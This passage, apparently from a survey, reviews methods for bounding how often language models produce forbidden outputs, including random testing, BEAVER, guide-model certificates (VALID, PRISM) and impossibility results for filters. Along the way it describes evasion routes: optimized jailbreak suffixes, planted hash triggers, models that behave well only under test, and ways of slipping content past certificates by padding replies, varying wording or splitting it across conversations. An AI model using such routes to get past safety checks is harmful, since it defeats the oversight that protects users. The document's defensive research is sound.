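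Random testing therefore rules out large sets with few trials, but small sets only with very many. The 3 billion clean trials needed to bound the measure by 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence would take 35 days at 1,000 prompts a second. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran very small language models, with one, two and four layers, on 2³² random prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each of eight distributions. If a model never produced a token chosen in advance during such a run, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the token's rate was below 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

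### Rare outputs that a search can find

Even a bound that small offers little protection against an adversary, who doesn't draw inputs at random and may find an eliciting input close to the starting prompt. Wu and Hilton's experiments show how much a directed search can achieve. They chose tokens that the models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random prompts, then searched for prompts that produce those tokens, using only 65,536 runs of the model. With that many random draws, the chance of finding a one-in-ten-million output is less than 1%.

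One of Wu and Hilton's searches repeatedly picks a position in the prompt and replaces its token, favouring replacements that should raise the target token's score. It estimates the effect of each replacement from the gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the input. They adapted this step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. The searches found prompts that elicit the target token often enough to give better probability estimates than any other method they tried.

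Some rare outputs are also hard to find by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a given code is computationally infeasible. But this difficulty would not protect against someone who planted a trigger. If a model misbehaves only when the hash of its prompt matches a stored code, whoever chose the code can know a prompt that works.

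### Specifying the prompts to draw

A tester can at least choose prompts that resemble the use they care about. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing distributions of such prompts. The tester represents the parts of a scenario as points in a graph, and the program picks some of them at random and turns them into a prompt. For a test of conversations, the points might be harmful questions, with links between similar ones. The program sends the model three linked questions, and the model passes only if all three replies are safe.

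Chaudhary and colleagues also wrote specifications for models that answer questions about driving scenes. In "Braking in Rain", the program randomly places a barrier in front of the car or omits it, and a driving simulator renders the scene in hard rain. The question is whether the vehicle needs to stop, and the correct answer is "yes" if there is a barrier and "no" otherwise. In a second specification, the road is clear and the question is whether a right turn is possible, so the correct answer is always "yes". The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the probability of a correct answer, each based on 200 samples.

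| Question | Model | Clear weather | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |

Chaudhary and colleagues call the last result a critical safety risk, but the model erred by advising against a turn that was possible, in one case because of poor visibility. LLaVA made a more dangerous error when it answered that a car facing a barrier did not need to stop. If that answer is the forbidden output, the braking intervals don't bound its probability, because they also count unnecessary stops as errors. To bound it, a developer would need to sample only scenes with a barrier.

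Two hundred samples cannot support a strong guarantee, because even if every answer were correct, the 95% interval would include failure rates up to 1.8%. The interval is valid only if the trials are independent, so the simulator and the program that judges the answers must not change or carry information from one trial to the next.

### When deployment differs from testing

Testing can also certify a system that filters its own replies. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) combine a language model with a guardrail model that checks each claim, roughly a sentence, as the language model writes it. If a claim looks unsafe, the system deletes it and tries again. To certify the system, they run it on N calibration prompts and average the guardrail's estimates of the probability that each reply is unsafe. From this they compute an upper limit on the true average that holds with probability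 at least 1 − δ. If every calibration reply scores zero, the limit is 1 − δ^(1/N), the same as the zero-failure formula.

The published theorem appears to guarantee that the risk score of a reply is below the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, but the inequalities in its proof only bound the average score. Suppose 9% of replies have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. With enough calibration prompts, the method would give a limit just under 0.10, and the average of 0.09 is below it. But 9% of replies exceed the limit, more than the 5% allowed when δ is 0.05.

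Kang and colleagues tested the system on two standard sets of harmful requests, using Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters and adding suffixes optimized to make those models comply. Every configuration certified for an average risk of 0.10 stayed below that level, but that level is far too high for an output that should never appear. The system took about seven seconds per reply, or under five when it stored intermediate results, compared with more than 40 seconds for generating ten replies and choosing the safest.

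The guarantee also assumes that calibration and deployment prompts are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of query or attack can break this assumption. If no prompt is more than K times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most K times the rate in testing, because each prompt contributes at most K times as much to it.

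Suppose 1% of test prompts end in nonsense characters, but 50% of deployed prompts do, and the distribution within each group, with and without nonsense endings, stays the same. K is then 50, and a tested limit of 0.001 becomes 0.05. An adversary who sends the same prompt every time makes K equal to 1 divided by that prompt's probability in testing. For random 100-token prompts, K is about 10⁴⁷⁰, so the inequality gives no useful limit.

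Wu and Hilton suggest a similar approach for detecting a model that behaves well only when it appears to be under test. The tester would draw from a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. Since K could be enormous, the tester would need to show that failures are far rarer than sampling can detect.

### Estimating what sampling cannot reach

*Importance sampling* tries to do this by drawing prompts from a distribution Q that makes the output more common. If a prompt x has probability P(x) under the original distribution and Q(x) under the new one, each sampled prompt that elicits the output counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. The average is then an unbiased estimate of the output's probability under the original distribution.

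Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives the forbidden output only if two particular tokens appear in two particular positions. A random prompt contains both with probability 1/50,000², or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The tester changes the distribution so that each position holds its trigger half the time and a random token otherwise. About a quarter of the prompts now elicit the output. Each is weighted by the ratio of its original probability to its new one, 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, so the average is the correct 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

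Now suppose that a second pair of tokens in the same positions also works, and the tester's search missed it. The true probability is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, but almost every run still gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The method is still correct on average only because about one draw in ten billion hits the second pair and counts as 4, which makes that run's estimate far too high. A tester who never sees such a draw has no sign that the estimate is too low.

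Cleverer sampling cannot turn such estimates into certificates if the tester knows nothing about how the model works. Suppose each possible prompt belongs to the eliciting set independently with probability ε. Any n different prompts, no matter how the tester chooses them, then all miss the set with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same as for random draws. Without some knowledge of the model, the tester therefore needs about 3/ε runs to rule out every model of this kind with 95% confidence.

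Wu and Hilton's *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* samples the vectors from which the model calculates its final scores. It splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimated probability is the share of these vectors that produce the target token. This method beat plain random sampling but did worse than the importance-sampling methods. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than always guessing the same probability.

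*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent, so the estimate can be biased. For example, suppose one part is a standard normal number a and the other is a or −a with equal probability, which makes them uncorrelated. If the output appears when their sum exceeds 6, its probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁴, but treating the parts as independent gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 60 times too low.

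Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it can detect risk without finding an eliciting input. Training a model to reduce an importance-sampling estimate amounts to training it on the failures a search finds. Training it to reduce an extrapolated estimate might also remove failures that no search can find, but it might instead teach the model to exploit errors in the estimate.

Their experiments covered only single tokens, greedy decoding and prompts made of independently drawn tokens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts broader kinds of behaviour from extreme quantiles of the elicitation probability, which are the values of p(x) at the most susceptible prompts. This could help predict how a model will behave as more people use it, provided that the most susceptible prompts in a small sample resemble those in a larger one. If one prompt in a billion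 contains a trigger unlike anything else, the highest values among a thousand prompts give no indication of it.

### Bounding one prompt from both sides

A developer who fixes the prompt can avoid sampling error altogether, because a language model calculates the probability of every possible next token. BEAVER, the verifier built by Wadhwa and colleagues, uses these probabilities to explore a tree of possible replies. It requires a forbidden output that no later text can undo, such as a leaked email address. For example:

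1. Before the first run, the forbidden output could have any probability between 0 and 1.
2. The first run gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" a probability of 0.1. Neither is forbidden so far, so the bounds stay the same.
3. After "Sorry", the model ends the reply with probability 0.95. This complete, permitted reply has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the forbidden output has a probability of at most 0.145.
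4. After "Sure", the next word is forbidden with probability 0.6. This adds 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 to the lower bound, and the verifier doesn't need to explore that branch any further.

The forbidden output now has a probability between 0.06 and 0.145. The difference, 0.085, is the total probability of the replies that BEAVER has not finished exploring. It always expands the most likely unfinished reply, since this can reduce the difference most. Both bounds are valid no matter when it stops.

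Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to 12 models, allowing 100 runs per prompt. The prompts asked for email addresses from a leaked collection, code in Rust, a response to a stereotype or a continuation of a toxic text. All but the email prompts included instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which BEAVER proved that the forbidden output has a probability above 10%.

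| Model | Leaked email address | Insecure code | Agreement with stereotype | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9% | 8% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 57% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64% | 57% | 12% | 50% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 66% | 10% | 82% | 2% |

The BEAVER paper compares its method with one that samples complete replies and adds up the probabilities of the distinct replies it finds. Across six models, BEAVER identified 25% of the code prompts as risky, while the sampling method identified 9% with ten times the budget. On the email prompts, where replies were limited to 16 tokens, both methods identified about 55% as risky.

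A model can score zero in the table and still be unsafe. On the stereotype and toxicity prompts, BEAVER used an average of 99 of its 100 runs on Phi-4, so it usually ran out before the bounds were close together. Even when the bounds are within 0.01, a prompt not marked as risky could still produce the forbidden output up to 11% of the time. Wadhwa and colleagues say that Llama-3.2-3B may appear the safest overall only because its bounds are looser.

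BEAVER's settings also limit how small an upper bound can be. To save memory, it discards unlikely continuations and counts their probability as undecided. The discarded probability averaged between 0.02 and 0.08 per prompt, depending on the task. The upper bound on the forbidden output's probability can't fall below the discarded amount, and the verifier stops once the difference between the bounds is less than 0.01. These settings are good enough to find a 10% risk but could not support an upper bound of 10⁻⁹.

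Keeping everything would not solve the problem for long replies. Suppose each token is one of two equally likely options, and the verifier can recognize a permitted reply only when it is complete. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the verifier must finish 99% of the possible replies, which is about 65,000 replies at 16 tokens but more than 10³⁰ at 100 tokens. Real models are often more predictable, especially at low temperatures, but the verifier must still account for nearly all the probability to establish a low upper bound, whereas it needs to find only some harmful replies to establish a lower bound.

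### Lower bounds that refute suppression

Nazeri and colleagues therefore concentrate on the lower bound. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt from an unrestricted model. The difference between the two groups' average internal vectors gives a direction associated with harmful text. The search expands likely unfinished replies whose internal vectors point in this direction. When it finds a harmful beginning, it adds that beginning's exact probability to the total. Because the direction only guides the search, the lower bound is valid even if the direction is wrong, though the search may then find little.

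The table compares the search with ordinary sampling on the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. At each step, the model samples from its 20 most likely tokens at temperature 1.

| Model and request | Harmful share of samples | 95% upper limit from sampling | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive for peaceful use | 0 | 28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | 0 | 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
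| Llama 3.2 3B, ways to rob a bank | 0 | 11.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 10% | 23.5% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A lower bound can refute a claim of suppression but cannot establish one. If a developer claims that p(x) is at most 10⁻⁹, the second row disproves this for that model and prompt, because p(x) is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. If the chatbot that handles 315 million requests a year received only this prompt, it would produce the forbidden output at least 126 times a year on average. The first row neither contradicts nor supports the claim, since the true probability could be anything from 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ upwards.

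The last row shows that a valid lower bound can be far below the true value. One in ten replies in a small random sample was harmful, but the search proved a lower bound of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ because it missed nearly all the harmful replies.

A positive lower bound also tells us little by itself, since a system that samples from all tokens can produce any finite reply. The size of the bound and the harmful replies the search finds both matter. For Phi-4, the search found an unlikely opening token after which the model named a forbidden ingredient. A developer can use such examples for further training.

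For a single prompt, importance sampling can estimate the actual risk better than such a loose lower bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws replies from a version of the model altered to be less safe and reweights them to match the original. This method can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would include a harmful reply only about 5% of the time. The estimate can still be too low if the altered model rarely gives some kind of harmful reply that the original can produce.

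### From one prompt to many

A bound for one prompt doesn't apply to other prompts, but a tester can compute bounds for a random sample of them. Wadhwa and colleagues placed 50 randomly generated jailbreak prefixes before one of the email requests. Using BEAVER, they proved that Llama-3.2-3B's leak probability was above 10% for 29 of the prefixes. At 95% confidence, between 43% and 72% of prefixes from that distribution would give the same result.

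Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER inside Lumos to bound the average probability of a leak. They drew 50 prefixes for each of ten email requests, averaged BEAVER's lower and upper bounds, and widened the resulting interval to account for sampling the prefixes. The average interval over the ten requests was 24% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and 10% to 61% for Llama-3.2-3B.

Their ordinary tests, with one sampled reply per prompt, gave a leak rate of 1% to 6% for both models. If both methods had used the same distribution of replies, they would have measured the same average, and such a large disagreement would be very unlikely. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the ordinary tests used the models' default decoding settings, whereas BEAVER considered all possible replies. A developer who wants either figure to apply to a deployed chatbot must therefore compute it with the temperature and token cutoffs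 that the chatbot uses.

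## Limiting the output whatever the input

Bounds averaged over prompts depend on which prompts the tester draws. A developer can avoid this by placing a check after the model and releasing only the replies that pass it. If the check depends on the reply alone, a reply that fails is blocked whatever the prompt. The developer doesn't need to find the eliciting set or know how large it is, and the guarantee holds for inputs with nonsense suffixes, prompts in untested languages and vectors fed straight into the network.

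### Banning an exact string

The simplest check is a *decoder mask*, which makes one exact string impossible. Suppose the forbidden output is the access code 4921. Before drawing each token, the system checks the text so far and sets to zero the probability of every token that would complete the code. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and draws a token. Producing the code would require drawing a token with probability zero, so p(x) = 0 for every input and the eliciting set is empty. This holds even if an attacker can set the network's final vector to any value, because the mask acts after the network computes that vector.

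The mask has to compare text rather than tokens, because a model might write 4921 as one token, as "49" and "21", or as four single digits. Four characters can be split in eight ways, and a mask that blocks only the usual split allows the other seven. The mask also has to catch tokens that finish the code and then continue, such as "21." with a full stop.

Near variants are a bigger problem. Suppose a prompt has led the model to write all but the last digit of the code, and the next token is "1" with probability 0.999 or a space with probability 0.0009. Masking "1" raises the probability of the space to 0.9, so the model will probably write "492 1". A person reads this as the same code, but the mask doesn't block it because the string is different. Masking can therefore make a disguised version of the output much more likely.

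An exact ban works best when only the exact string can do harm. If a chatbot can order drugs from a pharmacy system that responds only to messages beginning with "ORDER", masking that word prevents every order. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such *syntactic* rules, which match a pattern in the text, from *semantic* rules, which concern its meaning. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that syntactic rules could help protect the tools and data connected to a language model. Advice on tax fraud has no fixed pattern, so blocking it requires a different kind of check.

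### Comparing the reply with a guide model

Emde and colleagues designed a check called VALID for chatbots with a narrow purpose. It uses a second, much smaller language model, the *guide model*, which they train only on permitted text such as medical answers. The guide gives every possible reply y a probability G(y) without seeing the prompt. The main model gives the same reply a probability L(y|x), which does depend on the prompt x. For a reply of N tokens, the system works as follows:

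1. The main model proposes a reply y.
2. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), the system releases y. The developer chooses the number k, and a lower k makes the check stricter.
3. Otherwise, the system discards y and asks for another proposal. After T failed attempts, it declines to answer.

The guarantee takes three lines to prove:

1. In any one attempt, the main model proposes y with probability L(y|x).
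2. The system never releases y if L(y|x) is above 2^(kN) × G(y), so the probability of releasing y in that attempt is at most 2^(kN) × G(y).
3. There are at most T attempts, so the system returns y with probability at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The final bound does not depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt, including those written by an attacker who knows both models completely. Emde and colleagues call it an *atomic certificate* because it covers a single reply.

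For example, if the guide gives a 20-token piece of fraud advice an average probability of 1% per token, G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰. With k = 3, the threshold is 2⁶⁰ × 10⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²². If an attacker prompts the main model to repeat the advice word for word, L(y|x) might be 0.9, which is far above the threshold, so the system never releases the reply. If a different prompt gives the advice a probability of 10⁻²⁵, the reply passes the check, but the main model almost never writes it. As Emde and colleagues point out, an attacker who wants the reply to pass has to make the main model less likely to write it.

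This works only if L(y|x) is the system's actual probability of drawing the reply, including the effects of temperature and token cutoffs. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one reply with probability 1, and the check would reject it unless 2^(kN) × G(y) were at least 1. The system must also finish the reply before checking it, so it can't show the user words as the model writes them.

The threshold grows with N because the main model usually predicts even permitted text better than the guide does. Emde and colleagues give an example in which the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to tokens on the permitted topic and 0.01 to others. The ratio L(y|x)/G(y) is then 2^N for permitted replies and 10^N for off-topic ones. A fixed threshold that lets through a permitted reply of ten tokens (a ratio of 1,024) would also let through an off-topic reply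 of three tokens (a ratio of 1,000). An allowance per token separates permitted replies from off-topic ones at every length.

### The copyright rule behind it

Emde and colleagues adapted their rule from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023). Vyas, Kakade and Barak wanted to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data, so they split the data into two halves and train a separate model on each. If each work appears only once in the data, at least one of the two models has never seen it and is very unlikely to reproduce it by chance. The system releases a reply only if the main model's probability for it is at most 2^K times the probability that each of these two models gives it.

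VALID differs from this rule in three ways that affect the guarantee. First, the comparison models in the copyright rule take the prompt as input. Vyas and colleagues note that if the prompt contains a copyrighted text and an instruction to print it, even a model that was never trained on that text will print it. They consider this acceptable because the user supplied the text, but a developer who wants to suppress an output whatever the prompt can't accept it. VALID's guide avoids this problem because it doesn't take the prompt as input.

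Second, the copyright system generates replies until one passes. If replies to a given prompt pass with probability ν, this multiplies the bound by 1/ν, which an attacker could make very large by choosing a prompt whose replies rarely pass. VALID limits the factor to T by stopping after T tries.

Third, K is fixed, whereas VALID's allowance kN grows with the length of the reply. The growing allowance makes VALID practical for long replies but weakens its guarantee about a whole set of them.

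### What the medical experiment found

Emde and colleagues tested VALID with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the main model and a 184-million-parameter guide. They trained the guide from scratch on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a collection based on medical research, and then on Llama's own replies to such questions. Training took about two hours on eight high-end processors. For the forbidden outputs, they used answers to general-knowledge questions from SQuAD, with medical topics removed.

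With k set so that the check wrongly rejected 10% of permitted replies, 95% of the off-topic replies had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. The result was the same in two other tests, where the permitted topics were Shakespeare's plays and news about computer science.

Most strings of even ten tokens are already that unlikely after an ordinary prompt. VALID also guarantees that no other prompt can raise the probability above the bound. For the median off-topic reply in the medical test, the certified bound was 24 orders of magnitude lower than the probability that unprotected Llama assigned to the reply after its ordinary question.

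The worst off-topic reply is harder to control than the typical one. A *domain certificate* is a single upper bound, ε, on the atomic certificates for all forbidden replies. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁵ on the test sample required wrongly rejecting 15% of permitted replies. Even with that bound, the chatbot with 315 million requests a year could still give the worst tested reply about 3,150 times a year if every request tried to elicit it.

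Allowing five attempts instead of one reduces wrong rejections and raises the bound only by a factor of five. Emde and colleagues found that this roughly halved wrong rejections for most settings of k. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of wrong rejection, all five would be wrongly rejected less than 0.01% of the time. The much smaller improvement they found suggests that, for some questions, the check rejects nearly every reply the model proposes.

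Emde and colleagues also measured the effect on the PubMedQA exam, in which the model answers research questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe". Llama alone scored 73.4%. With the check set at ε = 10⁻⁵, the score fell to 66.7%, which means the check blocked about 9% of the correctly answered questions. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%, and the check blocked about 35% of them. They marked Llama's one-word answer but ran the check on the exam's own written explanation, so the results show how the check treats good medical prose. Llama's own explanations might be blocked more or less often.

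### Pretrained guides and classifier scores

A guide model trained only on medical text has learned little about other subjects, and its score for a reply may depend mostly on the reply's style. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a general language model with a billion parameters and trains it further on 20,000 medical replies and 20,000 off-topic ones. It does this in several ways, together called PRISM. One version, PRISM-GA, remains a language model and is trained to give off-topic text a very low probability. Another, PRISM-BC, replaces the probability with the score of a classifier trained to tell medical replies from others.

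They also retested VALID, using the guide that Emde and colleagues had released. The table shows scores on the PubMedQA exam.

| System | No certificate | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, original test | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, retest | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The large drop in the retest probably comes from the forbidden sample. The worst forbidden reply in the sample determines how strict k has to be, and Zhang and colleagues used a more varied sample that included real and synthetic chatbot conversations. In another of their tests, on 1,000 conversations with a range of chatbots, VALID had to reject more than half of all valid medical replies before its domain certificate fell below 1, and a certificate of 1 or more guarantees nothing. A developer could therefore get a strong or a useless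 certificate from the same guide, depending on which off-topic replies they happened to collect.

PRISM-BC's bound means something different, although it appears to provide a tight certificate with almost no downside. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they turn the classifier's score, which can be negative, into the positive number the formula needs. The three-line proof works for any positive score s(y) that does not depend on the prompt. If the system releases y only when L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × s(y), it returns y with probability at most T × 2^(kN) × s(y).

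Let s(y) be zero for replies that the classifier labels off-topic and very large for all others. The system is then an ordinary output filter. Each reply the classifier blocks has an atomic certificate of zero, valid for every prompt, and the replies it passes have no useful bound. A domain certificate on a test sample shows only that the classifier blocked every reply in the sample. This may also explain why PRISM-BC scored the same at both levels. If the classifier's scores for medical and off-topic replies are far enough apart, tightening ε by five orders of magnitude changes none of its decisions.

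One advantage of a real probability over a classifier's score is that the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. A guide that assigns high probability to some forbidden replies must assign less to the rest, whereas a classifier can accept any number of them.

### From one string to the whole set

An atomic certificate limits the probability of one exact wording. If every token in a 40-token fraud plan can be swapped for one alternative, the plan has 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², wordings. If each wording is certified to have a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to about 100. Since a probability can never exceed 1, this total doesn't limit the probability of producing the plan in any of its wordings.

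This gap could matter in practice. Suppose a prompt makes the main model choose evenly among those wordings, so that each has a probability of 10⁻¹². The check releases whichever wording the model draws, because 10⁻¹² is below the limit of 10⁻¹⁰. The user then gets a fraud plan every time, even though every atomic certificate remains true. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds over the forbidden set is intractable, because the set grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe it precisely. The per-prompt verifiers of Wadhwa and colleagues and Nazeri and colleagues do bound the total probability of a forbidden set, but only for one prompt.

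The fixed threshold in the copyright rule does bound the total. Vyas and colleagues prove this by adding up the inequality over all the replies in a set. Applied to a guide that ignores the prompt and a system that makes at most T attempts, the same step shows that the probability of any forbidden reply is at most

T × 2^K × G(F),

where G(F) is the guide's total probability of producing something from the forbidden set F. In the example above, with k at 5.35, the value that best separated medical from off-topic replies in Emde and colleagues' test, a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ for a 40-token reply corresponds to a G(y) of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. All 10¹² wordings together then have a probability of only about 10⁻⁶² under the guide. A fixed threshold would suppress them almost completely, but VALID multiplies each by 2^(5.35 × 40), or about 10⁶⁴.

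A developer could estimate G(F) by random testing. Because the guide receives no prompt, the developer has only one distribution to sample, and no attacker can change it. If none of 10 million texts drawn from the guide is forbidden, G(F) is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. With K = 10 and one attempt, the probability that the whole system produces a forbidden reply is then at most about 0.0003 for every possible prompt. This turns a distributional claim about the guide into a global claim about the chatbot. Someone has to judge whether the sampled texts are forbidden, but nobody has to list the forbidden set.

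However, K = 10 allows only short replies. If the main model gives permitted tokens twice the probability that the guide does, the check rejects every typical reply of more than ten tokens. A better guide would allow longer replies because the ratio would grow more slowly, but a guide that predicted medical text as well as the main model does would have to be a strong model trained only on medical text. The bound is also still far from 10⁻⁹, which would take about 3 trillion clean samples to reach.

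### Testing on a finite sample

Since nobody can list the forbidden set, Emde and colleagues compute the domain certificate on a finite sample of off-topic replies, and they state in their summary that the 10⁻¹⁰ certificate holds on a finite set of such replies. The guarantee therefore covers every prompt, but only the replies in the sample. For other replies, the sample provides the same kind of statistical evidence as a run of clean trials. Zhang and colleagues kept about 5,800 SQuAD answers after similar filtering. If a developer set k using 5,800 random off-topic replies, the 3/n rule would still allow about one in 1,900 replies from the same source to have a weaker certificate than stated.

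An attacker can also look for replies unlike those in the sample. Emde and colleagues removed answers that could have been about medicine, such as "10 million people every year", and focused on replies of at least ten tokens, reasoning that current models tend to give long answers. That is reasonable for measuring how well the check recognizes a topic, but short replies tend to have the weakest certificates, and an attacker can ask for them.

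The check has a different weakness on long replies, because it averages over all the tokens. At k = 5.35, each token multiplies the bound by 40.8 times the probability the guide gives it. A token with probability 0.001 shrinks the bound to about a twenty-fifth, while a typical medical token, at 0.05, doubles it. Forty tokens of fraud advice at 0.001 each would have a bound of about 10⁻⁵⁶ alone, but adding around 180 tokens of ordinary medical text to the reply would raise the bound to 1. Applying the check separately to every stretch of about 40 tokens would prevent this, and Vyas and colleagues suggest a similar comparison of subsequences for very long outputs. Checking each stretch would probably cause more false rejections, since one unusual sentence could block an otherwise normal answer.

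The guarantee also depends on the guide's training data. If some fraud advice slipped into the supposedly medical text, the guide might give it a high probability, and the certificate for that advice would be weak. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) reports the same practical objection to the copyright rule, which needs data free of hidden duplicates. Such data is hard to produce at the scale of a large model's training set. A narrow guide needs much less text, so checking that text is more realistic.

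### Right words, wrong question

Because the guide ignores the prompt, the guarantee holds for every prompt, but the probability the guide gives a reply can't reflect whether it answers the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for tax advice. The guide gives "Once a year" a fairly high probability because it is a good answer when a user asks how often a tax report is due. The system may then release the same words when a user asks how often to shower.

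No choice of k fixes this, because the certificate covers only answers, and what must be prevented is a particular answer to a particular question. Showing the guide the prompt would fix it, but the prompt could then influence both sides of the comparison, as it does in the copyright rule. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question, so that the reply becomes "You should shower once a year", which the guide can recognize as off-topic. PRISM has the same limitation, and Zhang and colleagues leave guides that use the prompt to future work.

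False statements on the permitted topic are another gap. Emde and colleagues expect that the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Zhang and colleagues tested this by reversing the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and having a language model write convincing explanations for the false answers. They measured how often each guide's score ranked a false explanation as more suspicious than a true one. Guessing would give 50%. VALID's guide scored 80%, slightly below the 84% of a general language model with no special training, and PRISM-BC scored 92%. Even with PRISM-BC, a threshold that blocked nearly all the false explanations would also block many true ones.

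### Filtering by meaning

Glukhov and colleagues argue that no check on outputs can reliably enforce a rule about meaning. They start with replies that contain computer programs, where a developer might want to ban certain behaviour, such as damaging files. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do, so no filter can block exactly the harmful programs.

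The theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory and running time. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real systems, whose outputs and memory are limited, though analysing what a real program does is still very hard. The theorem also rules out only filters that are always right. A filter that blocks every program it can't prove harmless never releases a harmful one, and a medical chatbot loses very little by never releasing programs.

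The second result applies to replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its output in any way the user asks, that the user can reverse the change, and that the filter has no information about which change the user chose. It also assumes that a forbidden text is still forbidden after being rewritten this way. Under these assumptions, any permitted reply could be a rewritten forbidden one, so a consistent filter has to allow every reply or none.

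Most developers face a smaller risk than this conclusion suggests. A short permitted reply cannot carry a long fraud plan unless the user's code for reading it already contains most of the plan. Glukhov and colleagues note that attackers usually don't know which outputs the filter permits, so they must rely on general-purpose disguises. These often produce text that looks nothing like medical prose, and a guide trained on medical prose should give it a very low probability. VALID may therefore handle disguised text better than a filter that checks for signs of fraud.

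Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can request harmless-looking parts of a forbidden output in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. The user has to know how the parts fit together, but no single reply breaks the rule. Cohen proves that the copyright rule has a similar weakness. The rule protects against one prompt chosen independently of the training data, but a model that satisfies it can still let a user recover a training text bit by bit over many prompts. VALID also checks each reply separately, so its certificates don't cover what a user can assemble from several. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

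Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion from cryptography. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take a set amount of computing time to solve, however many processors work on them. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, some model has harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the harmless ones. For outputs, they prove that every model has a counterpart with a similar running time whose replies are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can tell those replies from the first model's, even if the filter runs longer than either model.

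These theorems show that such models can exist, but not that any deployed model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues say that the model in their proof may be contrived, but they defend the result by noting that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial later led to real attacks. The output theorem also relies on a standard of harm that no feasible computation can apply. Ball and colleagues agree that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognize, and are more concerned with cases such as a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. Tax-fraud advice in plain English is much closer to the easy case.

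### How much a narrow purpose helps

A chatbot with a narrow purpose doesn't need an exact filter. It can reject anything that isn't clearly on topic, though it will sometimes reject a good answer. This is the usual reply to these results, and it is a good reply to the argument from Rice's theorem. VALID works this way. A general-purpose assistant can't do this, because fraud advice resembles the legitimate tax advice it is supposed to give.

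Ball and colleagues' results are harder to avoid by tolerating false rejections. Their theorem about prompts requires the filter to accept harmless prompts with high probability, so it doesn't formally apply if a developer gives up that requirement. But false rejections help only if the filter can tell harmful text from harmless text. If it can't, it accepts both at almost the same rate. Rejecting 15% of good medical questions would then stop only about 15% of the harmful ones, and stopping 99.9% would mean rejecting nearly everything.

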